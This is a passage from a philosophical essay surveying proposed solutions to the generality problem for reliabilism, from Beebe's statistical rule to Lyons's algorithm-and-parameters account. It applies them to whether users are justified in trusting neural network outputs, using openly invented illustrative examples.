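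Martin Jönsson tested this in three experiments, published in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). Two were free-naming studies, in which participants supply their own words instead of choosing from a list, and their results supported the existence of a basic level for belief-forming processes. In the third experiment, judgements about the reliability of basic-level processes correlated very strongly with judgements of justification and knowledge. Olsson adds that the examples were all everyday scenarios, that agreement about the type reached 100% for some of them, and that Jönsson designed the experiment so that the order of the examples couldn't affect the results.

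A follow-up supports the finding more than its explanation. In *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, Jönsson (2015) found that people converge on the same verbs, but that the verbs don't form a neat hierarchy like the one for furniture. He concluded that this doesn't refute any particular model of the basic level, but casts doubt on the general strategy behind such models. Olsson's rule depends on a hierarchy because it selects the broadest level that still carries the right information.

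Goldman raised another difficulty in correspondence with Olsson. John believes that he sees Susan, although something partly blocks his view. Seeing is reliable and partly blocked seeing is not, but seeing someone whose body is hidden and whose face is visible is reliable. Olsson replies that we should start from the most specific type under consideration, note whether it is reliable, and then choose the broadest type that matches it in reliability. John's process is therefore "seeing" if Susan's face is visible and "partly blocked seeing" if her face is hidden.

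Lyons objects that the most specific type could have only one member, so the single-case problem returns. Olsson expects people to run out of finer types fairly soon. They probably would, but the most specific type they happen to mention still determines the verdict, and the familiar word "seeing" is only a label added afterwards.

Lyons's larger complaint is that Olsson and Jönsson explain our judgements of justification, which may differ from justification itself. Olsson largely concedes this, calling his account descriptive and saying that it doesn't supply a method for finding the normatively correct type. The account may achieve his aim of showing that reliabilism fits the everyday concept of justification, but it is not enough for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. For example, everyone would say that GPT-4 was "counting letters" in the experiment that Ku and colleagues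 describe, but that description covers both its best and worst results, despite the gap between them.

### Whose problem is it?

Bishop argues that everyone faces the generality problem, including evidentialists. In his main example, a doctor called Sandra must decide whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a decision tree with three questions. If Sam's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was not above 91, he is at high risk. If it was above 91, he is at low risk unless he is older than 62.5 and has sinus tachycardia, a kind of fast heartbeat. Sandra knows that the tree is more reliable than doctors are, and she believes on that basis that Sam is at low risk.

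Her belief is surely justified, and any sensible theory should allow this. But why does the tree's record matter, rather than the record of some other type the process belongs to?

The answer has to rule out cases like Paula's. She balances her checkbook from noon to 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by saying that they belong to the type "beliefs I formed between noon and five", which is even more reliable than the type in Sandra's tree case.

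Bishop considers several ways in which an internalist, who thinks that justification depends on the believer's own mental states, might distinguish Sandra's belief from Paula's. Sandra decided in advance to use her method, but Paula could do the same. Sandra can reason that her belief is probably true because most beliefs produced in this way are true, but so can Paula. The internalist could instead say that only the facts about Sam justify Sandra's belief, not the tree's record. But Sandra may not have looked at enough of those facts to reach a view without the tree. And someone who learns from a known expert that Lincoln was the sixteenth president may have no other relevant information.

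Finally, the internalist could claim that some basic principle singles out the decision tree as a method that justifies beliefs. Bishop replies that a reliabilist could simply borrow this principle. He imagines Andres, whose mind happens to follow the same tree without his knowing it. Whatever makes the tree the relevant type for Sandra should make it the relevant type for him, because Paula's case has already shown that the differences between them are useless. Bishop claims only that all plausible theories "sink or swim together", not that the problem is unsolvable.

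Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that an evidentialist can explain why the beliefs in these examples are justified without facing a similar problem. One way is to consider everything each person knows. Paula knows that nearly all of her afternoon's successes were in arithmetic and that her last few beliefs were not. Sandra knows nothing of the kind about Sam. We can see that Sandra's total evidence supports her belief and Paula's doesn't, without first picking a type for either of them.

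This seems right about Paula, but it is harder to apply when several records give different figures. Suppose Sandra knew that the tree was right 95% of the time overall, 80% for diabetics and 90% in her own hospital, and that Sam was a diabetic in that hospital. She would have to decide which figure to use, a difficulty that philosophers of probability call the reference class problem. An evidentialist can say that Sandra's evidence is mixed and that she should be less confident. A reliabilist must still say which type is relevant, because on her theory the reliability of some type settles whether the belief is justified, whatever Sandra knows. To that extent Conee is right that reliabilism has a special problem.

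Even so, Bishop's argument matters for AI models whichever theory is correct. Someone who trusts a model's answer because of its test results reasons as Sandra does. But if the test mixed thousands of easy questions with a few of the kind that person cares about, they may be reasoning as Paula does.

### Two networks, one answer

None of these philosophers applied their views to neural networks, so the example below extends their views to an invented case. Two networks receive the same photograph of a leaf, and both output "elm". Both respond to the notches along the leaf's edge, and each got 96 of 100 test photographs right. One, the matching network, compares the notches with patterns it has learned for many species. The other, the dividing network, does arithmetic on the number of notches, like the numerologist, and its rule happens to work for the trees in the test.

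Comesaña's rule puts both answers in the same type because the networks base the same answer on the same evidence. If one of them had responded to a photographer's watermark instead of the leaf, the rule could have put their answers in different types. It distinguishes answers by the evidence a network responds to, not by how the network uses that evidence. Tolly's version could favour the matching network if trees outside the test count as similar enough. Olsson's approach would probably treat the two alike, since people would say that both networks were recognising a tree.

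Heller's answer would vary with the speaker. For a gardener asking about the trees in the test, the type might be "identifying one of these trees", and the networks are equally reliable. For engineers discussing how each network handles notches before using it in another country, the networks are not equally reliable. If the evaluator's purpose fixes the type, the engineers should distinguish the networks even before they discover the odd arithmetic.

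Wunderlich could include both kinds of description in his lists. The networks would have the same figures for their test results but different figures for their internal procedures, so the matching network would rank higher if none of its figures were lower. For an evidentialist like Conee, a user who has seen only the test results has equal reason to trust both answers, but has less reason to trust the dividing network once she learns how it works. Bishop would ask her why the procedure should now count for more than the 96 correct answers, but he offers no rule for deciding whether it should.

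## Beebe's statistical rule and its collapse, 2004 to 2021

The rules based on context, evidence and ordinary speech either ignore the difference between the matching network's procedure and the dividing network's, or let whoever is asking decide whether it matters. Beebe's *The Generality Problem, Statistical Relevance and the Tri-Level Hypothesis* (2004) proposed a rule under which the procedure always matters. The rule uses Marr's levels to discard most of the types a process belongs to, then statistics to choose among the rest. Goldman considered this one of four proposals that deserved special attention, but he doubted that the rule would always select a type. Dutant and Olsson's *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) confirmed this doubt by proving that the rule fails as Beebe stated it.

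### The two filters

Beebe called his first filter the tri-level condition. It requires all members of the relevant type to have three things in common with the process token that someone wants to assess:

- they solve the same information-processing problem
- they solve it by the same algorithm
- they run on the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same "complete set of fundamental cognitive capacities"

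The members need not be physically alike. The type "visual process" fails the condition because vision uses many algorithms to solve many problems. "Relying on leaf shape to classify a tree" comes closer because it suggests that the problem is pattern recognition, but it doesn't specify an algorithm. If we apply the condition to networks, which Beebe did not do, it separates the matching network from the dividing network. It also separates the sums done by mechanism A from those done by mechanism B, provided each mechanism runs a single algorithm.

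The condition doesn't exclude types with irrelevant details. If a type passes, so does every narrower type made by adding to its description, because the members of the narrower type still share the same problem, algorithm and architecture. For example, if "sums done by mechanism A" passes, so does "sums done by mechanism A on a Wednesday". Beebe accepted this and concluded that indefinitely many types pass for every token.

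His second filter is a statistical test. Let P(true | T) be the probability that a token of type T produces a true belief, which is how Beebe defines the reliability of T. A factor F is statistically relevant within T if it changes that probability:

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

For Beebe, a type is homogeneous if no factor, known or unknown, is statistically relevant within it. His rule is that a token's relevant type is the broadest homogeneous type that contains it and meets the tri-level condition.

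Suppose Smith recognises a tree from close by, in bright light, on a Wednesday. Let T be the broadest type that meets the tri-level condition for her belief. The figures below are invented, but the factors come from Beebe's illustration and from Dutant and Olsson's discussion of it.

| Type | Reliability |
|---|---|
| T | 80% |
| T, close by | 90% |
| T, close by, in bright light | 96% |
| T, close by, in bright light, on a Wednesday | 96% |

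Being close raises the reliability from 80% to 90%, so T is not homogeneous and we have to narrow the type. Bright light raises it again, so we have to add that too. Its being Wednesday makes no difference. If nothing else does either, the type in the third row is homogeneous and broader than the one in the fourth, so it is the relevant type, and it includes the lighting but not the day of the week. The rule also seems to avoid both of Feldman's problems, because requiring homogeneity keeps the type from being too broad and choosing the broadest homogeneous type keeps it from being too narrow.

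This works only if the last two figures are exactly equal. If people are slightly more tired midweek and the Wednesday figure is 95.9%, the day of the week belongs in the relevant type. Dutant and Olsson make the same point about Beebe's assumption that being a middle-aged man has no effect at all on how well someone sees.

### Why reliability collapses into truth

The proof uses a factor that Beebe overlooked, namely whether the belief turned out to be true.

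1. Take any type T that meets the tri-level condition and whose reliability is neither 0% nor 100%.
2. Divide its tokens into those that produced true beliefs, T+, and those that produced false beliefs, T−. Both of these narrower types meet the tri-level condition, because any narrower version of T does.
3. T+ is 100% reliable and T− is 0% reliable. Neither figure equals the reliability of T.
4. Producing a true belief is therefore a statistically relevant factor within T. So T is not homogeneous, and Beebe's rule can't select it.
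5. Any type that the rule does select must be 100% or 0% reliable. If the belief is true, the figure is 100%, since otherwise T+ would divide the type. If the belief is false, the figure is 0%, since otherwise T− would.

Mechanism A did 200 short sums and got 199 right, a reliability of 99.5%. Dividing these sums by outcome gives a type of 199 sums with 100% reliability and a type of one sum with 0%, so the original type isn't homogeneous. Because the rule favours broad types, it would even group the 199 correct short sums with the 20 long sums that A got right. The length of the sum, which was the best guide to A's accuracy, would then no longer matter.

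Dutant and Olsson present the result as a dilemma. A true belief formed by wishful thinking is unjustified, but Beebe's rule either assigns it no type, as Goldman feared, or assigns it a perfectly reliable one and so counts it as justified. Goldman's Nelson example raised a similar problem for the narrowest types because Nelson's belief was a necessary truth, but here every true belief raises it. Alston's remedy of counting possible cases as well as actual ones doesn't help, because the true beliefs among the possible cases are also all true.

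Kampa adds an objection that doesn't mention truth. His inference that he is writing his essay can be described so precisely, down to the date and time, that the type has only one member. Such a type has no parts to compare, so it is trivially homogeneous. It also has a perfect record, and presumably no interesting broader type does. The rule therefore selects it, and the single-case problem returns.

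### Ignoring small differences

One might object that the rule counts differences in reliability that don't matter. If we only want to know whether a process is reliable enough, a factor should matter only if it moves the type's reliability across the threshold. On this version of the rule, the change from 90% to 96% for Smith's belief would be irrelevant if the threshold were 85%.

Dutant and Olsson show that the collapse still happens. If a type is above the threshold but includes a false belief, T− falls below the threshold. If a type is below it but includes a true belief, T+ rises above it. With a threshold of 90%, a single mistake divides mechanism A's short sums, because the type scores 99.5% and the mistake on its own scores 0%. The argument holds for any threshold above zero, so it doesn't matter that Goldman left the threshold vague.

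Another repair is to count a factor as relevant only if it changes the reliability by more than some amount k. But any k below 50 percentage points leads to the same collapse. If a mixed type is at most 50% reliable, T+ differs from it by at least 50 points, and if it is more than 50% reliable, T− does. For example, if a type is 80% reliable and k is 20 points, T+ differs from the type by exactly 20 points and so doesn't count, but T− differs from it by 80 points and does.

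Dutant and Olsson think a larger value of k would be excessive, and mechanism A illustrates why. It gets 87.6% of all its sums right but only 40% of the long ones, a difference of 47.6 points. If k were 50, the length of the sum would not count as relevant, although it makes the difference between an excellent method and a poor one. Whether A's answer is wrong would still count as relevant, because A's accuracy on the sums it gets wrong is 0%, which is 87.6 points below its overall accuracy. Kampa adds that there seems to be no principled way to say which differences are large enough to matter.

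### Salmon's rule and the bad tree-spotter

Beebe based his test on a similar rule that the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon had proposed in 1971 to solve the reference class problem. Sandra would face this problem if she had several records for her decision tree. Similarly, if probabilities are frequencies, the chance that a particular house will burn down this year depends on whether we count fires among wooden houses or among all the houses in its town. The generality problem is very similar, with a process token in place of the house and a true belief in place of the fire.

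Salmon's answer was to use the broadest homogeneous class, but he allowed a class to be divided only if we can tell which members belong to each part without referring to the outcome. His example was drawing from an urn of red, white and blue balls, where the outcome in question is red. We may separate the draws made with the left hand, those made under a cloudy sky, or those that follow a red ball, but not the draws of a red ball itself, even if we describe red as the colour at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet.

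Beebe left this restriction out. Putting it back blocks the proof, because T+ and T− are defined by the outcome. But Dutant and Olsson argue that the restriction still lets in too many other factors. They imagine that Smith is very bad at identifying trees and takes any tree with fairly big leaves for a maple. Suppose, using invented percentages, that only 20% of the trees she calls maples are maples, but today she is standing among maples, where the same habit is right 90% of the time. Standing among maples is a statistically relevant factor, and it doesn't obviously refer to whether her belief is true. The rule could therefore count her belief as reliably formed, although it is plainly unjustified.

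Dutant and Olsson offer other factors that are harder to dismiss as hidden references to the outcome than "standing among maples" is, such as being where maples stood a few seconds ago, or being near DNA with a chemical structure that only maples have. A defender of Beebe's rule also cannot ban every factor that improves Smith's chances of being right, because bright light does that too.

They trace the difficulty to the purpose of Salmon's rule. The rule takes account of every factor that is settled beforehand and affects the outcome, so it gives the probability that a particular belief will be true in its exact circumstances. That kind of probability is reasonable to use when calculating the chance of a fire, but it is the wrong measure of justification, because lucky surroundings can make a careless belief very likely to be true.

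This objection has less force against someone who wants to rely on a network and doesn't care whether its outputs are justified. A forester who uses a crude leaf classifier in a maple plantation, for example, wants to know how often it is right there. But the rule fails for a different reason if the network always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose the short sum that mechanism A got wrong was 58 + 67. Salmon's restriction allows us to divide the sums by their digits, because the digits are fixed before the network answers and we can identify them without knowing whether the answer is right. Mechanism A then scores 0% on 58 + 67 and 100% on every other short sum. The rule collapses again, even though the division doesn't mention the outcome, because we can't tell which figure applies to a new sum without already knowing whether the network gets it right.

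### Natural kinds, and more than one broadest type

The last repair that Dutant and Olsson consider allows only natural kinds, by which they mean kinds that play a substantial part in some law of nature. There is little reason to think that "true beliefs produced by this process" is such a kind, and one may hope that "standing among maples" isn't either. The restriction also improves on Alston's proposal. The rule selects the broadest homogeneous type, which will usually be less specific than the type Alston chose, the most specific psychologically real one.

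Dutant and Olsson call this version promising, but they think Conee and Feldman's objection about the several sciences still applies to it. They consider three responses: (1) combining all the sciences into one huge classification, (2) applying the rule within each science and merging the results, and (3) reducing everything to physics. The first two produce mixed categories that may not be natural kinds. As for the third, it is hard to see how a purely physical description could be relevant to whether a process generally leads to true beliefs.

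This seems a weaker objection than the collapse. The tri-level condition already restricts the rule to problems, algorithms and cognitive architectures, so Beebe doesn't have to treat chemistry and psychology as equals. More seriously, the condition assumes that each token solves one problem. Smith could be identifying the species of a tree she sees, identifying the species of that particular tree, or finding out whether there are maples nearby. Dutant and Olsson argue that if Beebe assumes she is solving one of these in particular, he has assumed part of the solution to the generality problem. If he lets problems and algorithms be combined with "or", then "visual process" counts as solving one enormous problem with one enormous algorithm, and the condition no longer excludes it.

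They also show that there may be more than one broadest homogeneous type. Their example is abstract, but we can put it in terms of four attempts to recognise a tree:

| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Close by | Right | Right |
| Far away | Right | Wrong |

Suppose we may divide the attempts only by light and distance. All the close attempts are right, and so are all the attempts in bright light, but only 75% of the whole set are right. The close attempts and the bright-light attempts are each a homogeneous type, and neither type contains the other. An attempt that is both close and in bright light therefore belongs to two broadest homogeneous types, and the order in which we divide the attempts determines which one we reach.

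This is less damaging than it looks, because whenever a token belongs to two homogeneous types, the two are equally reliable, as they are in the table. The members they have in common form a narrower version of each type, and since neither type has any relevant divisions, that narrower type must have the same reliability as both. The verdict is therefore the same whichever type we choose. Olsson's point that a rule may find several types, provided they agree, covers this case. It doesn't cover the version restricted to natural kinds. The overlap between two natural kinds may not be a natural kind, so the two types could differ in reliability and lead to different verdicts.

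### Kampa's rule and Tolly's reply

Kampa agrees that Beebe's rule fails, but he thinks one more restriction can save it. He counts a narrower type as eligible only if it is narrower in the respects that the tri-level condition covers, so the processes that have its problem, algorithm and architecture must be only some of those that have the wider type's. For example, drawing an inference from what one perceives is a narrower problem than drawing an inference. Adding "at noon on 1 January" does not narrow the problem, the algorithm or the architecture, so Kampa can exclude the type that contains only his inference about his essay.

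The restriction also blocks the proof. Kampa imagines a type with five tokens, three that produce true beliefs and two that produce false ones. If the true and false beliefs come from the same problem, algorithm and architecture, the restriction forbids separating them, and the type keeps its reliability of 60%. In the same way, mechanism A's 200 short sums would keep their reliability of 99.5%. That figure would apply to the wrong answer as well as the right ones, so a false belief could still be justified.

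A critic could still describe someone's problem and procedure in such detail that only one process ever fits. Kampa replies that problems and algorithms are by nature things thinkers can share. If nobody else happens to share this particular problem and procedure, he thinks the difficulty comes from measuring reliability by actual frequency, and a reliabilist can count possible cases instead.

Lighting is harder for Kampa to account for. Fog isn't part of anyone's algorithm or cognitive architecture, so the new restriction seems to exclude a factor that Beebe's rule rightly kept. Kampa answers that a problem is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so it is defined partly by which inputs it includes. In his example, Smith sees a duck on a pond in good conditions and Jones sees one in bad conditions, perhaps in fog. Both correctly conclude that there is a duck in the pond, but because their visual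 inputs differ, they are solving different problems, and Smith's belief can be better justified.

Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that Kampa's rule has problems as serious as those of Beebe's original. On one interpretation, it sorts processes into types that are far too narrow. On another, it leaves unclear which beliefs are justified under reliabilism.

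Mechanism A's sums, which are not Tolly's own example, show how both problems can arise. Short sums are a smaller set of inputs than sums in general, so Kampa can treat adding short numbers as a narrower problem. This helps because A is much better at short sums than at long ones. But the single sum 58 + 67 is an even smaller set. If every smaller set makes a narrower problem, we can again divide the sums by their digits, and every type is always right or always wrong. If only some sets do, Kampa needs a principle for choosing which ones, and without it we can't tell what the rule implies about a given sum.

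Kampa suggests part of an answer in a note on colour. If Smith can tell mauve from purple and Jones can't, we can describe the input as mauve for Smith and as purple for Jones, even when they look at the same thing. Inputs would then be only as fine-grained as the distinctions the thinker draws. To apply this to mechanism A, we would have to find out whether the mechanism handles 58 + 67 differently from other short sums, and we can't tell that from a wrong answer alone.

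## Lyons's rule: algorithm and parameters, 2019

Kampa needed a way to tell whether a mechanism handles 58 + 67 differently from other short sums, and the rule Lyons proposed in *Algorithm and Parameters* would supply one. The rule classifies processes by the steps between input and output, and facts about the mechanism determine where one process ends and another begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it perhaps the most fully developed psychological answer to the generality problem.

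Under Lyons's rule, two process tokens belong to the same relevant type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic description and the same parameter values. The rule does not specify the range of evaluation, which Lyons treats as a separate problem.

### One function, three algorithms

An algorithm, in Lyons's sense, needn't guarantee the right answer, so a rule of thumb counts too. Multiplication is one function, and he describes three algorithms for it. Applied to 23 × 14, they work like this:

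- **Lookup table:** find the entry for 23 and 14 in a stored table and read off 322.
- **Repeated addition:** start from zero and add 23 fourteen times.
- **Partial products:** use the school method. Multiply 23 by 4 to get 92, multiply 23 by 1 and shift the result one place to get 230, then add the two.

Each step is itself a function, so a complete description must also include how the system carries it out. The school method, for example, uses a small lookup table for single digits. The description continues down to the operations that the hardware performs directly.

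If nobody makes a mistake, the answers alone can't show which of the three algorithms produced them. Lyons argues that psychologists nevertheless count processes by algorithm. Many of them think that people can read a word aloud in two ways, by looking up the whole word in memory or by converting its letters into sounds. But he says nobody thinks that recognising a ukulele by sight is a different process from recognising a candle. He therefore takes his list of algorithms directly from psychology.

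Lyons adds parameters because types defined by algorithms alone would be too broad. Someone might use the same algorithm in good light and bad, or drunk and sober. A parameter is a general psychological variable, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina, that systematically affects processing across a wide range of inputs. Which variables count depends on the algorithm. For example, multiplying by repeated addition takes longer when the numbers are larger, while the time for multiplying by partial products depends on how many digits the numbers have.

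For Smith and her maple, the relevant type is something like visual recognition of natural objects, with a certain image contrast, size on the retina and distribution of attention. The window pane that Conee and Feldman emphasized is not part of the type, because clear glass, unlike frosted glass, changes none of these values.

Parameters also help answer an objection from the philosopher Chris Tucker. Suppose someone's eyesight is reliable overall but unreliable on the rare occasions when a strong desire influences it, as when a novice prospector sees a yellow rock as gold. A reliabilist would apparently have to say that the prospector's belief is justified. Lyons replies that desire is a parameter because it systematically affects processing, so seeing under the influence of desire is a separate type with its own, lower reliability.

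### How the types avoid shrinking to single cases

We can represent any function as a set of input-output pairs, and we can split any set with more than one pair. Someone could therefore claim that going from dog-shaped images to "dog" is one algorithm and going from cat-shaped images to "cat" is another, and could keep splitting until each type covered a single input. Lyons blocks this by requiring the functions in an algorithmic description to be unitary. A function is unitary with respect to a mechanism if and only if:

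- the mechanism can compute the function, and
- no smaller part of the mechanism can compute any part of the function without help from other mechanisms.

Recognising dogs and recognising cats are one process if any damage that stopped someone from doing one would also stop her from doing the other, and two if some damage would remove only one of the abilities. Lyons thinks recognising dogs and cats by sight is probably one process, and recognising cats by sight and by sound is two, but he admits this is an educated guess.

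The test gives a principled answer to the problem of nested functions that troubled Alston. Smith's response to this exact leaf shape is a separate process only if some part of her visual system could produce it alone. For the same reason, recognising maples and recognising elms will usually belong to one process, although parameters may still separate them.

The lookup table is an awkward case for unitariness, though Lyons doesn't discuss it. If someone erases the entry for 23 × 14, the other entries still work, so the test seems to divide the table into as many processes as it has entries. Each process would always be right or always be wrong, and the single-case problem would return. Lyons could reply that the mechanism's function is to find an entry, and that the entries are the material it works on, not parts of it. This reply is convincing for a printed table, but less so for a system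 that stores facts and retrieves them with the same components.

Parameters could become trivially narrow too, so Lyons requires each one to figure in a psychological law that governs the algorithm. There are presumably laws about how contrast affects recognition, but none about looking at cows on a Tuesday in Cambridge. The slight midweek dip in accuracy that was a problem for Beebe's rule is not a problem for Lyons's, because the weekday figures in no law, and if tiredness causes the dip, the parameter is tiredness.

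The requirement also explains why truth is not a parameter, so the proof against Beebe's rule doesn't apply to Lyons's. A parameter has to affect the processing itself, and whether a belief turns out to be true doesn't. Lyons accepts that there are laws about accuracy, such as how it falls in poor light, but these laws describe the results of processing, not how the system gets from input to output.

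Lyons's rule was written for human minds, but we can try applying it to mechanism A. The rule doesn't allow us to separate A's one wrong short sum from the right ones. If the number of digits affects A's processing in a lawful way and the particular digits don't, the relevant type is short sums done by A. That type is 99.5% reliable, and it includes the wrong answer to 58 + 67. This seems right, but it depends on facts about A that we can't learn from its answers.

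Lyons concedes that he can't list the psychological laws, so he can't rule out having too many or too few parameters. Contrast and attention also vary continuously, so hardly any two tokens will share their exact values. He suggests grouping the values into ranges, or counting possible cases as well as actual ones. Possible cases matter for coins too, since we wouldn't conclude that a coin was biased because someone tossed it once and then destroyed it. Fixing the ranges in advance would stop a reliabilist from adjusting them to suit each case, but someone would still have to decide how wide to make them, and that choice could determine whether a belief close to the threshold passes.

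### Adding instead of multiplying

Suppose someone "multiplies" any two numbers by adding them. Asked for 2 × 2, she answers 4. Lyons thinks her belief is obviously unjustified, and his rule implies that it is. She uses one algorithm for every pair of numbers, and no psychological law singles out 2 and 2. Over the 100 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, her method is right once, so its reliability is 1%.

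This improves on the narrowest types, which made every belief in a mathematical truth perfectly reliable. Nelson's confused reasoning about his theorem now counts against him if the same algorithm would have led him to falsehoods elsewhere.

If a birdwatcher uses one algorithm for all birds and no parameter separates the species, Lyons's rule implies that all her bird beliefs are equally justified, even if she is unknowingly much better with some species than others. Lyons reports that Bishop and Kappel both told him they thought this was the wrong answer. He replies that lasting differences in accuracy usually do involve parameters. For instance, she might use seven distinguishing features to identify blue jays and only two to identify crows, and the number of features is a general variable that applies to far more than those two birds. Where no parameter differs, he accepts that her beliefs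 are equally justified, since the birds she gets right are like the 2 × 2 that the adder gets right.

Lyons accepts a similar verdict about logic. Suppose people judge an argument by briefly trying to picture a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false, and accept the argument if they can't. This method ignores logical form. If it is generally reliable, someone who uses it is as justified when she accepts an invalid argument as when she accepts a valid one.

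These verdicts make sense if justification is about how good a method is, as Lyons intends, and not about the probability that a particular belief is true. But anyone relying on the birdwatcher wants to know that probability. If they knew she was right about 95% of wrens and 30% of warblers, they would be foolish to use her average for both.

### Why psychology and not neuroscience?

Lyons says his typing has independent support because psychologists distinguished these processes without thinking about justification. He admits that the choice of psychological types over "neurocomputational" ones is "driven by epistemological interests", as is the addition of parameters. Unlike Alston, he doesn't claim that each token has one fundamental kind. He thinks psychological kinds are real, but no more natural than those of neuroscience or chemistry.

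This doesn't make the rule unprincipled in the way Conee and Feldman feared, because Lyons chooses a science once, for all beliefs, and then has to accept the results. One result is that a belief based on a hallucination can be unjustified even though the experience is indistinguishable from normal sight. Whether the belief is justified depends on whether the hallucination comes from ordinary visual processing or, like Macbeth's dagger, from fear and guilt. Lyons says he at first found this "appalling" and considered giving up the project.

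But someone could choose chemistry just as consistently, so consistency alone is not a good reason to choose psychology. Goldman's reason for preferring psychology concerned only people. Lyons says he adds parameters because the types otherwise miss distinctions that epistemologists need. This is a reasonable way to build a theory of human justification, because there are many shared judgements for the theory to fit. It does not justify using the same level of description for a system about which people have few such judgements, or for a purpose such as predicting errors.

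The levels aren't fully separate in his theory either. Suppose two people follow the same steps to recognise animals, but one of them uses separate brain tissue for dogs and cats. By the unitariness test, that person has two processes and the other has one. Facts about the brain therefore help determine how many algorithms there are, even though the types belong to psychology.

### Believing whatever an AI system says

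Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that the rule produces types that are too broad to settle justification unless we also narrow the range of evaluation. His example is a user who can't see a photograph and simply believes an AI system's report that it contains a dog. She takes the same mental steps whatever the photograph shows. The factors that make the system more or less accurate are hidden from her, so they don't affect her processing and aren't parameters. Buijsman adds that the system runs the same algorithm every time. All beliefs she forms this way therefore belong to one type.

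That type is unreliable over all possible inputs, which include images of pure static and vehicles at strange angles. In one experiment Buijsman cites, a vision model misclassified vehicles in 97% of their possible poses. Yet he thinks people can get justified beliefs from such systems in circumstances where they work well. He therefore keeps the broad type but counts only cases that resemble the actual one in both the input and the content of the belief.

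The adder is a problem for this proposal because if we shrink the range to 2 and 2, adding becomes a perfect way to multiply. Buijsman agrees that this would be wrong and replies that the range needs a minimum size, and that we must choose the range without looking at where the process succeeds. He is tempted to call the answer to 2 × 2 lucky, but he finds luck hard to define for necessary truths and leaves the case as a challenge for any account of the range.

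Lyons could accept a restricted range without changing his types, since his rule leaves the range open. In the abstract of an apparently earlier paper, *Cognitive Processes for Epistemologists*, he wrote that individuating processes goes a substantial way towards solving the generality problem but doesn't amount to a solution. However, the restriction could undo much of what his rule achieves. If the range includes only short sums, counting all of mechanism A's sums gives 199 out of 200, the same figure as for the narrower type "short sum done by A". A dispute about how narrow the type should be can then become a dispute about how similar the cases in the range should be. Tolly's account was incomplete on the same point.

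Buijsman's remark that the system always runs the same algorithm is also questionable, because whether the algorithm is the same depends on the level at which we describe the system.

### What the rule would need in a network

Lyons leaves open whether one psychological process can span several individuals, so it is unclear whether a network's workings can be part of its user's process. The simplest way around this is to apply his rule to the network alone, with outputs in place of beliefs. Lyons didn't do this, and the rule would need three things that psychology supplies for humans.

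Applying Lyons's rule would require a fact about which algorithm ran. An ordinary network performs the same series of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition, on every input, and only the numbers change. In that sense Buijsman is right. But if the algorithm is only this series, every answer from the model in the worked example belongs to one type, which is 79% reliable, and the rule doesn't distinguish mechanism A from mechanism B. To separate them, someone has to go beyond listing the operations and show that some of them together amount to an intermediate step, such as carrying a digit, and that the network took this step in one case and not in the other.

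The test of unitariness looks easier to carry out on a network than on a brain, because researchers can remove parts of a network and put them back. But it is easier to show that there are two processes than that there is only one. If removing a part stops a network from recognising dogs but not cats, there are two processes. If removing a part ruins both abilities, there may still be two, just as blinding someone stops her from recognising dogs and cats without showing that a single mechanism recognises both. To establish that there is only one process, we would have to rule out every combination of parts that could do either job without the rest, and a network divided into only 20 components has more than a million combinations to try.

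Damage also comes in degrees. If the network still recognises 40% of cats after losing a part, the definition leaves unclear whether it can still "compute" that part of the function. The problem with the lookup table also arises again if a network has memorised some of its answers. If removing one small component made it fail on 58 + 67 and nothing else, that sum would be a process by itself, with a reliability of either 0% or 100%.

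Finally, the rule would need laws of processing, and GPT-4's letter counting shows what one might look like. If the model's answers are systematically biased toward numbers that are common in ordinary text, then a number's frequency could be a parameter. Lyons allows features of the output to count as parameters when they reflect general differences in processing. But the accuracy figures of 97% for 30-letter lists and 17% for 29-letter lists depend on the true length, which a user doesn't know. Suppose the model saw 100 lists of each length and answered "30" whenever it got a 29-letter list wrong. It would have answered "30" correctly 97 times and incorrectly at least 83 times, so an answer of "30" would be right at most 54% of the time.

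It is harder to say whether such a pattern is a law or just a quirk of one model. Psychological laws cover many people with similar minds, but a network may not closely resemble any other. Lyons's treatment of parameters suggests a way around this problem, because he ties them to algorithms rather than species. For example, repeated addition takes longer with larger numbers in any system that does it one step at a time. Such a law could be applied to a new network only once someone had shown that the network runs that algorithm.

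## Reliabilism applied to trust in computer models, 2018 to 2026

To apply Lyons's rule to a network, someone would first have to find out which algorithm the network ran. That is a lot of work, and it may be unnecessary. People rely on calculators and weather forecasts without knowing how they work, and they seem justified in doing so. The reason for thinking that a reliabilist must nevertheless choose a description of a model's workings can be set out in five steps:

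1. Someone is justified in believing a model's output only if the relevant type of the process that led to her belief is reliable.
2. That process includes what happened inside the model between the input and the output.
3. There are several true descriptions of what happened inside the model, and they put it in different types.
4. Some of these types differ enough in reliability to change the verdict.
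5. So whether she is justified depends on which type is relevant, and reliabilists need a principled rule for choosing it.

Step 1 is part of reliabilism. The invented model with two mechanisms for addition shows how steps 3 and 4 can be true. A short sum done by mechanism A belongs both to the type "sums done by A", which is 87.6% reliable, and to the type "short sums done by A", which is 99.5% reliable. A threshold of 90% lies between these two figures. Step 4 need not hold for every model. If all the true descriptions gave figures above the threshold, the user would be justified whichever type was relevant.

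### Is the process only in the user's head?

One can avoid the conclusion by denying step 2. Goldman limited belief-forming processes to events in the believer's nervous system. On that view, a model is part of the user's surroundings, like the light she reads by. Her belief-forming process is believing the model's outputs, and the model's workings matter only because they affect how often those outputs are true.

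This removes the need to choose a level of description inside the model, but the user's own process still belongs to many types. When she accepts a short sum from the invented model, her process is both "believing this model", which is right 79% of the time, and "believing this model about a short sum", which is right 98.8% of the time. She still needs a rule for choosing between these types.

Sanford Goldberg argued in his 2010 book *Relying on Others* that when someone believes what a speaker tells her, the process that produces her belief includes the perception, memory or reasoning behind the speaker's testimony. Suppose Ann asks two neighbours when their last buses leave. One remembers the timetable and the other guesses, but both sound equally sure. Ann's two beliefs are equally justified if the process is only in her head, but if it extends into her neighbours, the belief based on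 the guess is less justified.

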